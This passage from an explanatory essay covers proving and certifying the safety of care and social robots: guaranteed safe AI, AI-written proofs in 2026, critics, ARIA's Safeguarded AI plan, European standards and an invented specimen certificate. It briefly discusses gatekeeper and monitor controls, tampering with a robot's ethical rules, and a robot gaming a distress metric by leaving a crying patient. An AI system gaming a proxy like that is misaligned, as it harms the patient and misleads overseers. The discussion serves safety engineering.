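His point about vulnerability is plausible, although a small set of rules is also easier to protect than a large program. Encryption can help, and a robot could confirm with a secure server that its rules are genuine. Designers must decide what happens if this check fails. Vanderelst and Winfield suggested disabling the robot, whereas in a later article Winfield suggested letting it continue without its ethical rules. Neither is obviously safe if the robot is helping a patient to stand. None of these measures would stop a dishonest manufacturer, who controls both the software and the keys, so Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that preventing misuse requires laws as well as engineering.

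Winfield also recommends fixing the ethical rules permanently in the robot's software, out of reach of users and support engineers. SLEEC@run.time instead lets staff replace the rules while the robot is working. A hospital could then correct a mistake like the one in rule S1 within minutes, but anyone who gained access to the upload function could replace the other eight rules just as quickly.

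## Will AI-written proofs make social robots certifiable?

AI-written proofs will probably make it routine to certify parts of a social robot, such as the software that limits its speed or protects its rules from hackers. They will not make the whole robot certifiable, because a certificate also has to cover the choice of rules, the sensors and the people in the home. By late 2026, AI systems were writing proofs that would once have taken experts years, but the main safety rules and standards for robots still did not require a proof of ethical behaviour.

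### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Proofs can be very hard to find but are easy to check, and *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) bases its case on this difference. A small, trusted program can check a proof from an untrusted AI system, and however clever that system is, it cannot prove something false. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want powerful hardware to run only programs that come with a proof that they meet their specification. People would choose the specification with AI's help, and AI would write the program and the proof. The program would usually be ordinary code rather than a neural network, because networks are too messy to verify easily.

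This would help with the ethical robot that Vanderelst and Winfield made aggressive by changing one line of code. If the specification requires the robot to choose the action with the best predicted outcome for the person, the altered program violates it. Nobody could supply a valid proof for that program, so the hardware would not run it. A dishonest manufacturer could still write a bad specification, but a hacker would need to do more than change one line.

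*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) names the research programme and defines its three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. This guarantee is close to the claim R ∥ E ⊨ φ, with E as the world model and φ as the specification, but it may also be a limit on the probability of harm.

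Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | A low level | A middle level | A high level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| Specification (0 to 7) | 1: human judges rely on their intuitions | 4: logical formulas with neural networks that link some terms to the world | 7: everything that people might want, in every context |
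| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 9: a proved limit on the probability of failure |

They consider only the top three verifier levels strong enough for a real guarantee. The world model can mix levels, for instance by combining a rigorous model of the robot's sensors with a looser one of the people around it.

They justify all this work by arguing that tests cannot rule out failures nobody has triggered yet, especially if somebody is trying to cause them. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. The comparison is more encouraging for a robot's brakes and motors than for its dealings with people, because no comparable theory exists of what upsets a particular patient.

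The approach does not require a perfect world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε in each step, and the robot provably meets its specification in the model for n steps, then it meets the specification in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose that a robot takes one step per second and that ε is one in a million:

| Period | Steps | Guaranteed probability of meeting the specification |
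|---|---|---|
| One hour | 3,600 | 99.6% |
| One day | 86,400 | 91.7% |
| Thirty days | 2,592,000 | 7.5% |

The true probability may be much higher, because a wrong model does not always lead to harm. But the guarantee becomes almost worthless within a month, even with a model that very rarely errs. One remedy is to approve the robot for short periods and verify it again before each renewal. This helps if engineers update the model between approvals, and it is practical only if proofs take little effort to produce.

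Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by allowing a whole set of possible behaviours instead of predicting one. This is sound, but it can leave a robot unable to move, as in the crowded canteen. Their brief example of a household robot does not resolve this difficulty. Its specification includes ensuring that no harm comes to humans, but its world model covers the layouts of homes, the tasks and the robot's own limits, and not how residents behave.

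### How strong AI provers are

The 2023 forecast that AI would make proofs cheap has largely come true for software. In July 2026, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, 2026) reported that an AI agent had proved, without human help, all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a logic for verifying programs that do several things at once. The agent also proved all 318 lemmas in another collection, where earlier AI provers had managed barely one in eight. *RAIN* (2026) describes a cheaper agent that proved over 90% of the theorems in a project published after the agent's language model was released, so the model had probably not memorised the answers.

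The next results concerned software that people already use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Tom Smith, 2026). In November, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind's agents had verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions.

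Both results have exact limits. Claude proved that programs exit normally when they start from one of 239 specific entry points and receive less than 64 megabytes of input. The proofs also assume a model of the processor and operating system (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). The Signal proof covers a small test program for conversations between two people, not the app's whole code library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

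Even with these limits, such proofs could remove many faults from robots. Most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified systems were crashes or hangs caused by the unverified code around the proved part. Proofs that compiled programs exit normally could rule out many of these bugs, and AI can now write such proofs for code that did not justify an expert's time.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

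When proofs are easier to produce, it also becomes more important to check what they prove. In *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026), an AI agent wrote part of the program and its proofs, and the proof checker Lean confirmed every step, leaving a human reviewer to check that the theorems expressed the intended properties.

That task can be difficult even in mathematics. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the example is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed but would reject any attempted proof.

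A statement that is true but too weak causes more trouble than a false one, because its proof succeeds. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. According to the Xena Project, readers may also need to read thousands of lines of definitions to find out what a theorem means.

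If a rule in a robot's specification is too strict, the proof fails and an engineer investigates, but a rule that is too weak may go unnoticed because the proof succeeds. For example, an AI system could quickly prove that a hospital robot obeys the rule "examine the patient, or otherwise visit them", even if the robot visits every patient without examining any of them.

The proof checker also needs to be correct. Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault that can make a checker accept a false proof. The risk is manageable because a second, independently written checker is unlikely to have the same fault.

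### Missing rules, missing data and harms nobody can define

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that the advocates were promising far too much, because a proof concerns symbols and there is no complete set of rules for biology or human behaviour on which to base it. His example was self-driving cars. Their developers have spent heavily on safety and use formal methods, but no car comes with a guarantee that it will not crash.

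Dickson pointed out that even with complete rules, engineers would need data about the starting conditions. Mapping about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so nobody will soon have a full description of a person to put into a model. Some harms are also hard to define. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context, and no formula determines when this counts as misinformation. A customer who receives a proof about a machine also has no simple way to confirm that it describes the machine in front of them.

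The software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds made a related case in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and maintains a popular tool for testing programs against stated properties, but he considers the weights of large neural networks far too complicated to reason about. In his view, proving safety relative to a world model does not solve the problem, because somebody must then show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. He supports using AI to write verified software, but denies that this can replace other work on AI safety.

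Nora Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, answers both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Her main reply is that a model can be reliable without being precise. For example, predicting only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is enough if the equipment is safe at any lower temperature. Similarly, a robot's model does not need to predict where a patient will step if it contains a correct limit on how fast the patient can move. Such a model needs much less data than a simulation of the patient's body.

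Ammann largely agrees that the weights of big networks are intractable, but the proposal is to check a network's actions before they are executed, as a shield does, rather than verify the network. If reality departs from the model, a monitor can hand control to a simpler backup. She also argues that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that it is better to write them down. Martinez Suñe, who works on the same research programme, rejects Dickson's description of the goal as a failure rate of zero, since a specification can allow a small probability of harm.

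These replies work well for collisions, where engineers can justify limits on speed and force. One commenter on Ammann's article asked how anyone could do the same for human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. This is the harder question for a social robot, and Ammann concedes much of the point. She considers the approach less suitable where outcomes depend on what individuals do, and unpromising for chatbots.

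Her reason is that the behaviour of a large group can be predictable even when that of each member is not. Suppose that each of a million homes has a 1% chance of switching on a kettle in a given minute, independently of the others. The expected number of kettles is 10,000, and the actual total will usually be within 200 of that. An engineer can therefore prove something useful about the electricity grid without predicting what any household will do. A care robot serves only one household, so it can't rely on averages to predict whether the resident will get up.

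Hatfield-Dodds seems right that the proof moves the problem, but moving it can still help. Measuring how fast patients walk is easier than inspecting billions of network weights, though defining what counts as manipulating patients may not be. He also complains that advocates cite simple, well-understood settings to argue that guarantees are feasible, but powerful general AI to argue that they are necessary. The same complaint applies to claims about "verified ethical robots" if the proof covers only a small ethical layer but the advertising implies that it covers the whole robot.

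### What becomes cheaper

The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because both sides expect AI to help with proofs. They differ mainly on how much it will help with everything else:

| Task | How much do cheaper proofs help? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prove that an ethical layer follows its rules | a great deal | the Asimov proofs for three tasks, which took days each |
| Prove that the surrounding software does not crash | a great deal | the code that connects a verified program to a network |
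| Repeat a proof after an update | a great deal | a smart home whose user edits its contexts |
| Choose the rules | indirectly | whether to override a patient who refuses help |
| Make the model fit the home | indirectly | the patient who crawls under the light beam |
| Recognise distress or consent | hardly | the patient who nods but misheard the question |

The proofs about Asimov's laws could become more general as well as faster. Instead of searching through every combination of comparisons, a theorem prover could derive the result for any number of tasks from the assumption that the comparisons never form a circle. This argument is simple compared with the proofs that AI systems wrote in 2026.

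AI can indirectly help designers choose rules by finding cases in which two versions of a rule lead to different actions, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. Suppose designers cannot decide whether a robot should call for help "unless the person does not assent" or "unless the person refuses". An AI system could show that the two versions differ when the person is unconscious, and most people would then know which one they want. This would have caught the fault in the ALMI home robot's rule much earlier. However, a person still has to make the choice, and the system may miss the case that matters.

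Stronger AI can also make a poor specification more dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable substitute for harm may work in ordinary situations but fail once a capable system optimises for it. For example, a robot told to minimise recorded signs of distress might learn to leave the room whenever a patient begins to cry.

### ARIA changes its plan

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been testing these ideas since 2024 in a £59 million programme. The programme's first plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would work out the consequences of another system's actions and keep them within agreed limits. The programme would demonstrate a gatekeeper in at least one practical setting, such as balancing an electricity grid. Dalrymple hoped that success would persuade scientists worldwide that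 such guarantees were feasible, and that governments and companies could then agree to use the most advanced AI only in this way.

Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the plan from May 2026, changes much of this:

| | First plan | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised AI | £18 million for fine-tuning models | cancelled, with the money moved to tools for modelling and proof |
| International agreement on gatekeepers | a central hope | "less likely" in time, so the focus is on making society more resilient |
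| First applications | physical systems such as grids and supply chains | cybersecurity |

ARIA changed its Safeguarded AI programme mainly because general AI models had improved faster than expected. The programme's web page says that better tools now seem more useful than specialised models to operate them. ARIA cancelled a planned second round of funding for physical applications, although existing projects continue, and put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects.

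This postpones the demonstrations that would be most informative about robots, but it is not evidence that guarantees for physical systems have failed, since ARIA gave urgency and the pace of AI as its reasons. "Robotics in human environments" appears only in an appendix of possible applications. Robots may still benefit indirectly, because a care robot with verified software is harder to hack.

The new plan also incorporates part of the critics' argument. Ammann writes that as proofs multiply, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so people need to audit these carefully. The programme is funding tools that show auditors hidden assumptions and surprising cases, as well as research on how the people affected can have a legitimate say. Like Dickson, she notes that an outsider needs good reason to believe that a proof describes the actual system. Cryptographic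 signatures can link a proof to a particular program, but someone still has to inspect physical parts such as the brakes.

### Reactions, rules and principles

Certification means that an independent body confirms that a product meets stated requirements. Michael Fisher, Viviana Mascardi, Kristin Yvonne Rozier and colleagues proposed a way to organise this for autonomous machines in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2021). They divide a machine's decisions into three levels, which the table applies to a care robot:

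| Level | What it covers | Example | What a proof could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | fast, low-level control | brake when something is in the way | the robot stops within a set distance if its brakes work as assumed |
| Rules | explicit instructions for known situations | call for help within two minutes of a fall | the program follows the rule whenever it registers a fall |
| Principles | broader aims for situations that the rules do not settle | weigh a patient's safety against her privacy | the program follows a given ranking of the two |

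This division is useful because a regulator can ask for different evidence at each level. For reactions, physical tests matter as much as proofs. Rules suit formal verification best because somebody has already written down the required behaviour. For principles, a proof can confirm that the robot applies a ranking consistently, but a regulator would also need to know who chose the ranking and how it works in cases that people care about. A regulator could reasonably approve a robot for the two lower levels alone if the robot hands unsettled cases to a person.

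An assurance case can combine these kinds of evidence. It is a structured argument that divides a claim, such as "this robot is acceptably safe in this care home", into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. The evidence might be a proof, a test report or a record of interviews with residents. Industries such as nuclear power and railways already use safety cases. In 2023, Zoe Porter and colleagues at the University of York extended the method to ethics, with claims about benefits, harms, people's autonomy and the fair distribution of risks.

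An assurance case is only as good as its weakest necessary step, and that step is easy to miss in a long document. A machine-checked proof might make it even easier to miss if a reviewer is so impressed by the proof's certainty that they fail to ask about the sensors. But in an assurance case, engineers can state an assumption next to the proof that depends on it and cite the test that supports the assumption.

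### What the standards require

Three documents are especially relevant to a care robot sold in Europe or Britain in late 2026, and none calls for a proof of ethical behaviour.

The British standard BS 8611:2023 deals most directly with ethics. It advises designers to look for ethical hazards, such as deception, loss of privacy and overdependence on the robot, and to assess and reduce the risks much as they would with physical hazards. Because it is a guide, it sets no requirements that a robot could pass or fail.

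The EU Machinery Regulation is binding, but it applies only from 20 January 2027. Until then, the Machinery Directive of 2006 remains in force. The new regulation requires manufacturers to assess risks, including those from behaviour that a machine develops as it learns. Such a machine must stay within its defined task and area of movement, and people must be able to correct it at any time. If machine learning performs a safety function, an independent body must assess the product.

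Some of the regulation's requirements come close to ethics. Manufacturers must take account of the psychological stress that interacting with a machine may cause, and autonomous machines must respond to people appropriately and communicate what they are going to do. An engineer could turn parts of this into formulas, for example that the robot always announces a movement before it starts. The regulation does not require such formulas, and it does not define "appropriately".

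The international standard ISO 13482 covers the safety of personal care robots, and its revision widens the scope to service robots in general. It requires manufacturers to prevent unacceptable risks from a robot's wrong decisions as well as from its moving parts. Manufacturers can demonstrate compliance through inspections, measurements, practical tests and examination of the software. A proof could support the software examination, but the standard is about physical safety and does not require a proof.

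Regulators could ask more of manufacturers now that proofs take less work to produce. Aviation offers a precedent, because its software guidance has allowed formal proofs in place of some tests since 2011. Regulators could sensibly start by requiring a machine-checked proof for a short list of precise properties, such as speed limits and protection against unauthorised changes to the rules. Requiring proof that a robot "behaves ethically" would be a mistake, because manufacturers could choose a definition that is easy to meet.

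### A specimen certificate

The following certificate is for an imaginary robot that helps one woman in her flat. All the numbers are invented. Each row lists separately what engineers proved, assumed, tested and left to people.

| Behaviour | Proved | Assumed | Tested | Left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | the robot never exceeds 0.5 metres per second and stops within 23 centimetres of a stop command | the brakes respond within 0.2 seconds and slow the robot by at least 1 m/s² | the sensors detected a person in 995 of 1,000 trials, including trials with someone on the floor | whether the resident finds the robot frightening |
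| Calling for help | if the robot registers a fall, it places a call within 2 minutes unless the resident clearly refuses | the robot has power, and its speech recognition does not mistake another answer for a refusal | the robot registered 380 of 400 staged falls, and 396 of 400 test calls connected | whether to respect a refusal if she seems confused |
| Sending video | the robot sends no video unless somebody has pressed "yes" for that recipient | the resident pressed the button herself, and nobody put pressure on her | 27 of 30 volunteers could explain what they had agreed to | whether she understands and agrees |
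| Reporting missed tablets | the robot reports every dose that it records as missed within an hour | she swallows the tablets that she takes from the dispenser | the record matched a nurse's count for 588 of 600 doses | whether the robot should report her at all |
| Conversation | nothing about what the robot says | none, as there is no proof | reviewers found 6 cruel or dangerous replies in 5,000 conversations | whether she should have a robot that talks |

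Under the proof's assumptions, the robot travels 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 metres before it brakes and 0.5² / (2 × 1) = 0.125 metres while braking, for a total stopping distance of 0.225 metres. If worn brakes achieve only half the assumed deceleration, the robot needs 0.35 metres to stop, so the proof no longer applies to it.

A buyer should not look only at the proofs, as the row about falls shows. The robot registered 95% of the staged falls, and 99% of the test calls connected. If these failures are independent, about 0.95 × 0.99 = 94% of falls lead to a connected call, provided that the resident does not refuse one. This figure depends on how well the robot detects falls and connects calls, so a better prover cannot raise it. The true figure for this resident may be lower, because volunteers who fall onto a mat may not fall as she does.

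The certificate needs an expiry date and should name the exact software version. It should lapse early if someone changes the software without supplying new proofs, if a monitor finds that the brakes have become too weak, or if another person moves in. After a software update, an AI system could probably renew the proofs overnight, but somebody would still have to repeat any tests the update affects and ask the resident whether she wants the robot to keep reporting her missed tablets.
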